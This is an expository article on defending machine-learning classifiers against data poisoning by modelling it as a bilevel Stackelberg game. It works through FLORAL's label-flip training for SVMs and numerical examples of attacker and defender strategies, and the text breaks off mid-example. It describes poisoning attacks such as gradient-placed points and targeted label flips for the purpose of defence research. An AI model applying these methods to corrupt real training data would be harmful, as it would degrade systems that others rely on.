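# Training against data poisoning as a bilevel Stackelberg game: formulation, gradient methods, convergence and cost

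## Poisoned data, leader-follower games and nested optimisation

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. One defence is for the defender to corrupt the data during training, as harmfully as possible, so that the finished model depends less on any few examples. Training then becomes a contest between an attacker, who corrupts the data, and a defender, who trains the model on it. The mathematics for such contests comes largely from a 1930s economic theory in which one firm commits to a decision and another responds. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, a defence of this type for data with flipped labels.

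### Training, and three ways to corrupt it

A classifier learns from $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The input $x_i$ might be the word counts of an email, and the label $y_i$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for ordinary mail. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$, and a loss function $L$ measures how badly the model does on one example. Training means looking for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

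$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Every example carries the same weight in that sum, whoever supplied it.

An attacker can add points, alter the inputs of existing points, or flip labels. Adding points is often easiest, because many training sets grow by collecting whatever data is available. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trains on those messages starts to reject legitimate mail too. Altering data already in the set usually requires breaking into the defender's database, which is why Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard it as the less realistic threat.

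Flipping a label leaves the input unchanged, so a defender who inspects only the inputs will find nothing odd. But crude flipping is a weak attack, and NIST notes that it may take a large share of bad samples to degrade a whole model. When Lu and colleagues added digits mislabelled by a fixed rule, equal to 3% of the training set, the accuracy of a small image-recognition network went from 99.13% to 99.12%. The choice of which labels to flip matters a great deal. In some settings the attacker cannot change labels at all. For example, someone who submits malware to a threat-intelligence service controls the file, but antivirus software supplies the label. Poisoning without control of the labels is called clean-label poisoning.

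A budget limits how much of the data the attacker can change. Without one, the attacker could replace the entire training set, and the attacker's problem would be trivial. The budget may be a number of labels or a fraction of the training set, as with the 3% above.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, tries to lower overall accuracy until the model is useless. A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen examples while working normally on everything else. A backdoor attack tries to make the model misbehave on any input that carries a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. A backdoor attacker must both poison the training set and put the trigger on a live input. FLORAL's evaluation concerns overall accuracy, so the indiscriminate case is the relevant one.

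Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to a finished model, for instance by misspelling "cheap" so that a spam filter misses it. The two are easy to confuse because the defence against poisoning takes its name and much of its method from adversarial training, the best-known defence against evasion. An evader can try an input on the model and see the result at once. Poisoning leads to a nested optimisation problem because the poisoner affects the model only through training, so finding out what a given corruption does means, in principle, training the model again.

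### Leaders and followers

In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm, the leader, fixes its output first, and a second firm, the follower, sees that output and then picks its own. Suppose both firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If the leader makes $q_1$ and the follower makes $q_2$, the follower earns $q_2(12 - q_1 - q_2)$, which is largest at its best response, $q_2 = (12 - q_1)/2$. The leader can work this out in advance, so it expects to earn $q_1(12 - q_1)/2$, which is largest at $q_1 = 6$. The follower then makes 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

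If both firms choose without seeing the other's choice, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Here each firm produces 4 and earns 16. The leader's output of 6 is not part of a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would rather produce 4.5 when the follower produces 3. Producing 6 benefits the leader only because it cannot change its output afterwards.

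Suppose instead that the firms take turns, each responding to the other's latest quantity. If the leader starts at 6, the follower chooses 3, the leader moves to 4.5, the follower moves to 3.75, and both quantities approach 4. Taking turns therefore leads to a different outcome from having the leader commit first, even though one firm moves after the other in both cases. Many training procedures update the attacker and defender alternately, so they too may end up somewhere other than the leader-follower solution.

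A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond optimally, together with that response. Whether the attacker or the defender should lead is a modelling choice with real consequences. In support of sequential rather than simultaneous play, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that a defender who plays a Nash equilibrium is safe only if the adversary plays it too, there is just one equilibrium, and the adversary learns nothing about the model before acting. A spammer who can send test messages through the filter breaks the last condition.

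### One problem inside another

Write $u$ for the leader's choice and $v$ for the follower's. The leader wants a small value of $F$, the follower a small value of $f$, and both values may depend on both choices. The leader's task is then a bilevel problem:

$$\min_{u \in U} \; F(u, v^*(u)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^*(u) \in \arg\min_{v \in V} f(u, v)$$

The leader chooses $u$ from the permitted set $U$ to minimise $F$ when the follower responds with $v^*(u)$, the choice from the permitted set $V$ that minimises $f$ for that $u$. The leader's outer problem is called the upper level, and the follower's inner problem is called the lower level. A player who wants to maximise something minimises its negative.

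The two-firm example fits this form exactly, with $v^*(u) = (12 - q_1)/2$. Poisoning fits too. In the attack that Lu and colleagues study, $u$ is the set of poisoned points, $v$ is the model's parameters, and $f$ is the loss on clean and poisoned data together. The attacker wants the trained model to do badly on a separate clean set, so $F$ is the negative of the loss on that set. Here $v^*(u)$ is the outcome of a training run and has no known simple formula.

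The symbol $\in$ allows for the follower having several equally good responses, and the leader's outcome may depend heavily on which one the follower chooses. Brückner and Scheffer have the leader prepare for the response that is worst for the leader, but one can also assume the follower chooses the best one for the leader. Convergence proofs often assume that the lower level has exactly one solution because this removes the ambiguity.

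Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them in a reasonable time as they grow. In practice, people settle for gradient methods.

### Slopes, walls and flat places

With a single parameter $w$, the loss can be drawn as the height of a curve above a horizontal line. Gradient descent moves $w$ downhill, with longer steps where the curve is steeper. For example, if the loss is $(w-3)^2$, $w$ starts at 0, and the size of each step is 0.1 times that of the slope, then the slope at 0 is $-6$ and the first step moves $w$ to 0.6. The next three steps move it to 1.08, 1.46 and 1.77, shrinking as $w$ approaches the minimum at 3. With many parameters, the method uses the gradient, which is a list of slopes with one for each parameter.

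If $w$ must stay between 0 and 2, the fifth step, which would land at about 2.02, leaves the permitted range. Projection moves $w$ to the nearest permitted point, which is 2. Every further step pushes $w$ to the right and projection returns it to 2, the best permitted value, even though the slope there is not zero. A gradient step followed by such a correction is called a projected gradient step. When each parameter has its own lower and upper bounds, projection clips each one separately. If the constraints also include an equation that ties the parameters together, finding the nearest permitted point is a small optimisation problem that the computer has to solve at every step.

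The curve $(w-3)^2$ is strongly convex, meaning that it bends upwards by at least a fixed positive amount everywhere, so it has exactly one lowest point. A trough with a flat floor is convex but has many lowest points, so a follower whose loss has that shape has no single best response. The curve $w^4$ has only one lowest point, but its curvature falls to zero there, so it is not strongly convex and gradient descent becomes very slow near that point.

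Curves with several dips are harder to minimise. The curve $(w^2-1)^2$ has valleys at $-1$ and $1$ and a hump between them at 0. Its slope is zero at all three points, which makes them stationary points. Gradient descent with small steps ends in the right-hand valley if it starts slightly to the right of 0, but it never moves if it starts exactly at 0. If the curve is tilted a little, one valley becomes deeper, but descent can still settle in the shallower one. A theorem that guarantees convergence to a stationary point therefore does not guarantee that the point is a good solution.

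### Support vector machines and their dual variables

A support vector machine (SVM) is a two-class classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. In the simplest case the boundary is a flat surface, and the predicted class is the sign of $w^\top x + b$. For a training point with label $y_i$, the quantity $y_i(w^\top x_i + b)$ is positive if the point lies on the correct side of the boundary. It is at least 1 if the point also lies on or beyond the edge of the margin, a buffer zone around the boundary.

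Real data rarely separate perfectly, so the machine may leave some points short, at a price. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, state the training problem as

$$\min_{w,b,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2} w^\top w + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The first term keeps the margin wide, $\xi_i$ is the amount by which point $i$ falls short of the margin, and $C$ is the penalty per unit of shortfall.

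The same problem has a second form, the dual, with one variable $\lambda_i$ for each training point. In the notation of Bal and colleagues it is

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^\top Q \lambda - \mathbb{1}^\top \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^\top \lambda = 0, \;\; 0 \le \lambda_i \le C$$

where $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j)$, $\mathbb{1}$ is a list of ones, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. With a plain dot product as the kernel the boundary is flat. Other kernels give curved ones. The constraints are the kind just described, a pair of walls for each variable plus one equation tying them together, and the equation contains the labels. Flip a label and the permitted set itself changes.

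The predicted class of a new input $x$ is the sign of $\sum_j \lambda_j y_j k(x, x_j) + b$, so $\lambda_j$ determines how much training point $j$ influences the boundary. Deleting a point with $\lambda_j = 0$ would not change the boundary. Points with $\lambda_j$ strictly between 0 and $C$ lie on the edge of the margin.

A point at the cap is one that the machine fails to separate cleanly. In the derivation of the dual each shortfall $\xi_i$ has its own multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$, and at the solution $\lambda_i + \mu_i = C$ and $\mu_i \xi_i = 0$. If a point falls short, $\xi_i$ is positive, so $\mu_i$ has to be zero and $\lambda_i$ has to equal $C$. Its weight has gone as high as the price allows and the point still lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. (Strictly, a point at the cap can also sit exactly on the margin's edge, but that is a coincidence of the numbers.)

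Suppose a support vector machine with $C = 1$ is trained on three points on a line, at $-1$, $1$ and $3$, with labels $-1$, $+1$ and $+1$. The boundary falls at 0, and the dual variables are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The point at 3 is far from the boundary and has no influence on it. If an attacker flips that point's label to $-1$, the optimal classifier outputs $-1$ everywhere, and the dual variables become 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The only dual variable at the cap $C$ belongs to the point at 1, whose label is correct. If the attacker had flipped the label of the point at 1 instead, the boundary would have moved to 2 and only that point would have been on the wrong side.

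A large dual variable marks a point that matters under its current label, and a point whose dual variable is at the cap is not necessarily poisoned. The size of a dual variable therefore doesn't directly identify which label flip would do the most damage. FLORAL's simulated attacker nevertheless chooses its targets by the size of their dual variables. The three-point example can't show how well this rule works on data sets of thousands of points, but it is a reason to treat the rule as a heuristic.

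### From spam filters to poisoned training sets

The game-theoretic work began with evasion. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set up a game between a spam filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each change to a message. They defined its solution as a Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play, but gave up on computing one because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Instead, they solved for one move by each player in turn. The filter trains on untouched data, the spammer finds the disguise with the smallest penalty for each message against that filter, and the designer rebuilds the filter to expect those disguises.

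Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla introduced the leader-follower form in 2009. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the adversary moves first and perturbs the whole training set of a linear classifier. A genetic algorithm, which breeds better candidates from a population of earlier ones, then searches for the equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer reversed the order in 2011. Their learner commits to a model first, and their adversary, like the spammer of 2004, acts after training, transforming future data in response to the model. They also wrote the game explicitly as a bilevel program. Under some conditions, mainly that the adversary's loss is smooth and convex and that the adversary can move points freely in the model's feature space, they could replace the lower level with an equation and use a standard solver to find local solutions.

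Poisoning had a separate history. NIST dates the first known attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms to 2006. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the gradient version for support vector machines. The attacker copies a training point, flips its label, and moves the copy step by step in whatever direction most increases the retrained machine's loss on a validation set. That loss is not convex in the position of the attack point, so the method stops at a local maximum. On pairs of handwritten digits, a single added point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

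Those figures come from example runs with 100 training images, where one point is 1% of the data. Lu and colleagues later found that this attack and a successor became less effective as the training set grew, with the poisoned fraction held fixed. The figures show how much one well-placed point can harm an SVM trained on so few images, but they are weak evidence about large data sets.

The bilevel formulation has held up better than the numerical results. Wang and Luan (2026) still use it in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey that extends to large language models. The attacker chooses the data in the outer problem, and the defender trains the model in the inner problem. FLORAL uses the same mathematics for defence, with the defender as leader.

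## Writing the game down: who moves first and what each side wants

A bilevel model of poisoning must specify which side moves first, what each side wants, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how the follower chooses among equally good responses. Papers on poisoning differ on all four points, and the best defence under one set of choices can be poor under another.

### Who leads

If the attacker leads, the game follows the calendar, with the poison first and the training second. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poisoned points, $V$ the separate clean data on which the attacker measures the damage, and $L(S, w)$ the loss of a model $w$ on a data set $S$. In symbols, the attack of Lu and colleagues is

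$$\max_{P} \; L(V, w^*(P)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_w L(D \cup P, w)$$

The defender here does not suspect an attack and trains as usual on all the data, including the poison. This makes the defender's response predictable, which the attacker needs as the leader.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, put the defender first. The defender chooses $\alpha$, the attacker sees it and chooses $\beta$, and each side has a utility, $u_D$ or $u_A$, that it wants to be large:

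$$\max_{\alpha} \; u_D(\alpha, \beta^*(\alpha)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta^*(\alpha) = \arg\max_{\beta} u_A(\alpha, \beta)$$

Their application is evasion, so $\alpha$ can simply be the finished model.

In poisoning this doesn't work. Once training is over, the model no longer depends on the training data, and an attacker who corrupts the data at that point is too late. A leading defender therefore has to commit to something that the attack can still affect, such as a filter or a whole training procedure. Write $r$ for the rule and $w(r, P)$ for the model that the rule produces from $D \cup P$. With $G$ for the attacker's gain, the defender's problem becomes

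$$\min_{r} \; L(V, w(r, P^*(r))) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^*(r) \in \arg\max_{P} G(r, P)$$

This is expensive. Judging one rule means searching over attacks, and judging one attack means training a model.

FLORAL simplifies the game by having the defender commit to the current values of the dual variables. A simulated attacker flips labels in response, and the defender then takes one more training step. The flips still matter after the commitment because the SVM's formula includes the labels as well as the dual variables. The game is practice for the defender, since no real attacker waits for each training step. Bal and colleagues let the simulated attacker see the dual variables because they hold that security should not depend on secrecy. They add that an attacker without access could train an SVM on whatever data is available and use it to choose targets.

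Lu and colleagues point out that either side can realistically move first, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning. The attacker leads when someone trains on scraped web data without considering what it might contain. A defender-led game better fits a spam filter that retrains every week by a known procedure, since spammers can study the procedure before they send anything. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) also has the defender lead, because attackers can learn through reconnaissance how the defender has set up the sensors.

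To lead, the defender also needs information about the attacker. In Naveiro and Ríos Insua's model, the defender knows the attacker's utility function, which is a strong assumption when the attacker is anonymous.

### A filter against two kinds of poison

A small example shows how much the order can matter. The defender chooses either a strict or a loose filter to remove training points that lie too far from the centre of the data. The attacker places poison either far from the honest data or near it. Far poison does 10 units of damage under the loose filter and none under the strict one, which removes it. Near poison survives both filters but does only 2 units of damage. The attacker's gain equals the damage. The defender's loss equals the damage, plus 3 units if the filter is strict, because the strict filter also removes honest points.

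| | Far poison | Near poison |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | defender loses 3, attacker gains 0 | defender loses 5, attacker gains 2 |
| Loose filter | defender loses 10, attacker gains 10 | defender loses 2, attacker gains 2 |

If the two sides take turns responding to each other, they never settle down, unlike the two firms in the earlier example. The attacker responds to the strict filter by moving the poison near, which raises its gain from 0 to 2. The defender then loosens the filter, which cuts its loss from 5 to 2. The attacker moves the poison far and gains 10, the defender tightens the filter again, and the cycle repeats. In each of the four cells one side would rather switch, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

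If the defender leads, the attacker responds to a strict filter with near poison, for a loss of 5, and to a loose filter with far poison, for a loss of 10, so the defender's best choice is the strict filter. If the attacker leads, far poison gains nothing because the defender responds with the strict filter. The attacker therefore chooses near poison, the defender responds with the loose filter, and the defender loses only 2. The defender does better going second, unlike Stackelberg's leading firm, which profited from going first. But a loss of 2 is optimistic, because the defender would have to see what kind of poison is in the data before choosing a filter, and a defender who could see that might be able to remove the poison directly.

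A defender who moves first can lower its average loss below 5 by committing to make the filter strict with some probability $p$. Far poison then gains the attacker $10(1-p)$ on average and near poison gains 2, so the attacker prefers far poison when $p$ is below 0.8 and near poison when it is above. The defender loses an average of $10 - 7p$ against far poison and $2 + 3p$ against near poison. Both losses equal 4.4 at $p = 0.8$, and at any other $p$ the attacker's preferred poison causes a larger loss.

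The attacker may know the 0.8 but must not see the outcome of the draw. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that if the follower sees which option came up, randomising cannot beat the best single option. Here it would be worse, because the defender would lose 5 four times in five and 10 the rest of the time, or 6 on average. The 4.4 is also an average, and against far poison a defender who trains a single model still has a one-in-five chance of losing 10.

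Randomising also helps an attacker who moves first. If the attacker commits to far poison with probability 0.29, the defender loses 4.42 with the strict filter and 4.32 with the loose one, so it picks the loose one. Randomising therefore raises the defender's loss as follower from 2 to 4.32, which removes most of the advantage of moving second.

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse the same contest with a filter of any radius and simultaneous moves. The best attack on a fixed filter puts the poison just inside its edge. The defender's best reply is to tighten the filter slightly. The attacker then moves the poison further in, and this repeats until poison is no longer worth placing. The defender then has no reason to filter and widens the filter again. They conclude that a pure equilibrium exists only if two thresholds in the model happen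 to be equal.

In their mixed equilibrium, the damage from a poisoned point at a filter's edge, multiplied by the point's chance of surviving, is the same for every filter in the mixture. The example above satisfies this condition, since $10 \times 0.2 = 2 \times 1$.

Ou and Samavi tested the idea with an SVM on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. A roughly even mixture of two filters, one removing the outermost 5.8% of points and the other 15.7%, gave 85.6% accuracy. Three filters gave 86.1%, or about seven more of the 1,381 test emails classified correctly, and adding more filters made little difference. They report that both mixtures beat every fixed filter, but they show the fixed-filter results only in a graph, so the margin is hard to judge. The results are some evidence that mixing helps on this data set, but they show little about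 how large the benefit is.

### Does the attacker want exactly what the defender fears?

In a zero-sum game the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss in every cell of the table. The filter game is not quite zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing when the strict filter throws away honest points. Losses that don't benefit the other side are common. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), about vehicles that train a model jointly, each side's payoff includes a deduction for attacking or defending, and neither deduction is added to the other side's payoff.

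Such a discrepancy is sometimes harmless. Suppose the attacker also gained from the waste of honest data, so that its gains in the strict row became 3 and 5. When the defender leads, neither side's choice changes, because the strict filter adds the same 3 to the gain from both attacks. When the attacker leads with a single kind of poison, far poison now yields 3 and near poison 2, so the attacker switches to far poison and the defender loses 3 instead of 2.

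In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection, which concerns evasion. Both sides there care about the classification error, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong. On any one input the error is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful slope for a gradient method. People replace it with a surrogate, a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. This is safe for the defender, since a low surrogate guarantees a low error, but not for the attacker, since a high surrogate doesn't guarantee a high error.

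Their example is easy to put into numbers. A classifier has ten classes, and the attacker can produce one of two outputs:

- The correct class gets probability 0.11, one other class gets 0.09, and the remaining eight get 0.10 each. The classifier is still right.
- The correct class gets 0.49 and one other class gets 0.51. The classifier is wrong.

The usual surrogate, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In base 2, it is 3.18 for the first output and 1.03 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first output, which does not cause an error.

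The remedy is to give the two sides different objectives. The defender keeps the surrogate $\ell$. The attacker maximises the amount by which the score of some wrong class exceeds the score of the right one, which is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. Write $f_w(x)_j$ for the score that model $w$ gives to class $j$, and $\eta$ for a change to the input whose size may not exceed $\varepsilon$:

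$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\, \ell(f_w(x + \eta^*), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{j \ne y} \big[ f_w(x+\eta)_j - f_w(x+\eta)_y \big]$$

Robey and colleagues prove that an attacker who solves this inner problem finds a misclassification whenever one exists. In the ten-class example, the attacker correctly chooses the second output.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. As an attack, the new objective came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that takes much more computation, on nine leading models. Training on this better-founded game mainly kept robustness from declining and did not raise its peak. With the standard method, accuracy under attack peaked at 46.7% and fell to 39.9% by the end of training. With the new objective and the same number of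 attack steps, it peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%.

The argument needs some changes before it applies to poisoning with two classes. For a single input, the usual surrogates grow as the score moves towards the wrong class, so maximising the surrogate finds an error if there is one. But a poisoner corrupts one training set, and the resulting model classifies every test point.

Suppose an SVM is tested on ten points with the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$, where $m$ is how far a point lies on the correct side of the boundary. One attack leaves nine points with zero loss and puts the tenth at $m = -11$, for an average loss of 1.2 and an error of 10%. Another puts all ten points at $m = -0.1$, for an average loss of 1.1 and an error of 100%. An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses the first. The mismatch between loss and error therefore remains, but it comes from adding up losses over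 many points, not from having many classes.

Poisoning can also be simplified to a zero-sum game, $\max_P \min_w L(D \cup P, w)$, in which the attacker tries to raise the defender's training loss. That loss includes the loss on the poisoned points themselves, so the attacker can raise it with points that are impossible to fit but barely change the model. Lu and colleagues object that this objective need not reflect any effect on test data, and in their experiments it produced much weaker attacks.

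Bal and colleagues reject a zero-sum version of FLORAL, citing Robey's argument and adding an objection specific to SVMs. In that version, the attacker flips labels while the model stays fixed. Flipping a point at $m = 5$ moves it to $m = -5$, for a hinge loss of 6, while flipping a point at $m = 1$ moves it to $m = -1$, for a loss of only 2. The attacker therefore always flips the points farthest from the boundary, which are the easiest to spot, and the defender never trains against flips near the boundary. The objection is plausible for large data sets, where a distant outlier has many neighbours to outweigh it, but in the earlier example with three training points, the distant flip was the one that ruined the classifier.

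FLORAL's attacker instead flips the labels of the points with the largest total of dual variables. This makes the game non-zero-sum, but it doesn't ensure that the attacker's new objective is the right one. Robey and colleagues prove that their attacker's objective leads to real errors, whereas the size of the dual variables is only a heuristic. FLORAL has in effect replaced one proxy for test error with another.

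An advantage of the zero-sum model is that the defender doesn't have to know what the attacker wants. Suppose that near poison in the filter game adds one unit to the defender's loss for cleanup, which the attacker doesn't care about. The defender's loss against near poison rises to 6 with the strict filter and 3 with the loose one, while the attacker's gains stay the same. A defender who trusts this description of the attacker uses the strict filter with probability 0.79. The attacker then slightly prefers far poison, and the defender loses 4.47. If the attacker turns out to want only to do harm, it uses near poison instead, and the defender loses 5.37.

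A defender who treats the game as zero-sum uses the strict filter with probability 0.7 and loses 5.1 against either kind of poison, whatever the attacker's aims. In this example, acting on a belief about those aims reduces the loss by 0.63 if the belief is right and increases it by 0.27 if it is wrong.

By the same reasoning, the surrogate can still give some guarantee. If the defender can compute the largest surrogate loss that any permitted attack could cause, the error cannot exceed it. Certified bounds against poisoning rest on this kind of argument, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they write that the surrogate voids all guarantees on robustness. The bound may still be useless, as with the 3.18 above, because the error can never be more than 1. For neural networks, a gradient attack also usually finds less than the true maximum, so the loss it finds is not a guaranteed upper bound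 on the error.

Zero-sum games are also easier to solve. When each side has finitely many options and may randomise, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that the order of play does not affect the result. Conitzer explains that the leader's best mixture is then also a Nash equilibrium mixture, which linear programming finds efficiently. Ou and Samavi's game is zero-sum, so their mixtures also suit a defender who moves first, to the extent that they approximate the equilibrium.

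When the game is not zero-sum, the order of moves matters again. In one of Conitzer's examples, the first player earns 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to an action, and almost 2.5 by committing to a mixture. Linear programming still finds the leader's best mixture efficiently in such games, whereas nobody knows an efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium. These results require a list of options short enough to write down, which is possible for a menu of filters but not for all possible poisoned data sets.

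### What the attacker may do

The attacker's permitted set puts the threat into mathematical form. For added points it might be all sets $P$ with at most $\varepsilon n$ members, where $n$ is the number of clean points. For flipped labels, the constraint in FLORAL is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_i \ne y'_i\} = k$$

where $y'_i$ is the label after the attack and the sum counts the changes. Budgets in different papers are easy to misread. In Lu and colleagues' work $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the clean data, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the poison makes up half of the combined training set. An attacker who can only add points never controls all of it, whereas one who can alter existing points might.

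Even with a budget of only 10 flips among 1,000 labels, the attacker has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ options, far too many to train a model for each. Bal and colleagues give this as another reason for using a sum of dual variables as the attacker's objective. The sum is largest when the attacker picks the $k$ largest variables, so sorting them solves the follower's problem. This makes the game tractable, though the flips it finds may not be the most damaging.

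Label flips can also force FLORAL's defender to change the dual variables it committed to, because they change which dual variables are permitted. In the three-point SVM, the dual variables 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy $\sum_i y'_i \lambda_i = 0$ until the attacker flips the second label, which makes the sum $-1$. The defender then has to choose new dual variables after the attack, although the term "leader" implies that its first choice is fixed.

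A budget limits how much the attacker changes, but it may still allow changes that no real attacker would want. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give the example of a spam email about a compromised account. Rewording it slightly fools their classifier and keeps the message intact. Replacing it with random letters fools the classifier even better, so a simulated spammer with no restrictions sends gibberish, and the defender learns to resist an attack that no real spammer would use. They therefore represent each email as a list of numbers and require the modified version to have a cosine similarity of at least $\delta$ to the original. The reworded email scores 0.992 and the gibberish 0.735, so setting $\delta = 0.9$ allows the rewording but not the gibberish.

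This restriction doesn't limit how large the numbers can get, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, not their magnitudes. Once the simulated spammer finds a permitted direction that the classifier accepts as legitimate, it can multiply all the numbers by 10 or 1,000 to make the classifier more confident without changing the similarity. The spammer can always improve, so in theory it has no best response. A limit on magnitude would fix this.

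### When several responses are equally good

Let $S(u)$ be the set of the follower's best responses to the leader's choice $u$, and let $F$ be the leader's loss. When $S(u)$ has more than one member, the optimistic version of the problem assumes that the follower picks the one that suits the leader best, and the pessimistic version the one that suits the leader least:

$$\text{optimistic:} \;\; \min_u \min_{v \in S(u)} F(u, v) \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic:} \;\; \min_u \max_{v \in S(u)} F(u, v)$$

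In the original filter game the two versions agree. At $p = 0.8$ the attacker is indifferent between far and near poison, and the defender loses 4.4 either way. The two versions agree in every zero-sum game, because the leader loses the same amount whichever of its equally good responses the follower picks.

In the version with the extra cleaning cost, the attacker is again indifferent at $p = 0.8$, but the defender now loses 4.4 to far poison and 5.4 to near poison. An optimistic defender chooses 0.8 and expects to lose 4.4. A pessimistic defender stays just below 0.8, so that the attacker strictly prefers far poison. The loss is 4.47 at 0.79 and 4.407 at 0.799. It keeps falling as $p$ approaches 0.8 from below, but at 0.8 the pessimistic loss jumps to 5.4. The pessimistic problem therefore has no exact solution, although the defender can get as close to 4.4 as desired.

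*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this is the normal situation. If the payoffs of a finite game are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment under the optimistic assumption is unique. It is either a single option to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixture of options to which the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader. The original filter game is an exception only because its payoffs have a special structure.

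As in the example, the leader can usually avoid the tie with almost no extra loss by shifting the mixture slightly. Bulinski and colleagues warn against shifting too little. At 0.799 the attacker gains 2.01 from far poison and 2 from near poison, and an attacker who overlooks this difference of 0.01 may increase the defender's loss by almost a full unit. At 0.75 the attacker would have to overlook a difference of 0.5, but the defender accepts a loss of 4.75 in exchange for this safety.

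The pessimistic assumption is the cautious one when the defender leads. If the attacker leads and the defender wants to know how bad things could get, the cautious choice is the optimistic assumption, under which training ends in whichever of the equally good models serves the attacker best. Such ties are a practical concern if many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well.

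FLORAL's formulation tends to produce ties because every point at the cap has the same dual variable, $C$, so the attacker's objective ranks them equally. With 50 points at the cap and 10 flips to make, there are about ten billion equally good responses, which may have very different effects on the model. FLORAL's attacker flips a random selection from a larger group of high-ranking points. This exposes the defender to more varied attacks in training, but it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic, and it does not protect against the worst of the tied attacks.

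Benfield and colleagues use a pessimistic formulation explicitly. The defender chooses a classifier, the spammer finds all the permitted emails that best evade it, and the defender prepares for the most harmful of these. Earlier pessimistic models, including Brückner and Scheffer's, relied on conditions that give the attacker a single best response. Benfield and colleagues drop those conditions and solve a system of equations that holds at stationary points, so the classifier they find may not be the best one.

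It has been proved that ties occur, but the ones constructed in the proof are rather harmless. The spammer changes two features of an email so that the effects on the classifier's score cancel out. The score and the defender's loss stay the same, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions give the same answer for such ties.

Benfield and colleagues trained on the 2,000 oldest items in a set of emails and in a set of product reviews, and tested on later years. Their classifier beat ordinary logistic regression in every year, but they plotted the best of their settings for each year separately, which favors their method. Their comparison over 100 random starting points is more informative. In it, the loosest similarity limit gave the worst typical performance, and restricting the spammer made results much more consistent than in an unrestricted pessimistic model. They did not test an optimistic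 version of the same game, so the gains could come entirely from the restriction rather than from pessimism.

A companion paper, *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It applies the pessimistic model to predicting numbers, with examples such as a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. On data about wines and houses, error was lowest when the simulated attacker controlled only one or two training examples. With many more, it generally rose back to about the level of ordinary regression. In both papers the attacker changes data after the model is in use, so the results are evidence about evasion. The experiments did not test whether pessimism or tighter limits on the attacker would help as much against poisoned training data.

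## Computing gradients through the other side's response

When the attacker leads, the poison affects the attacker's validation loss only through the trained model. To improve the poison by gradient steps, the attacker has to estimate how the trained model would change if the poison changed slightly. An example with one poisoned number and one model parameter shows how the main methods do this and where they fail.

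The defender has nine clean training values $c_1, \dots, c_9$, which average 0, and wants to estimate their mean. The attacker adds a tenth value $x$ between $-5$ and 5. The defender's estimate $w$ minimises half the sum of squared errors:

$$f(x, w) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{9} (w - c_i)^2 + \tfrac12 (w - x)^2$$

The slope of $f$ in $w$ is $10w - x$, so the defender's best response is $w^*(x) = x/10$. The attacker measures the damage on separate clean data with an average of 0.2, and wants to maximise

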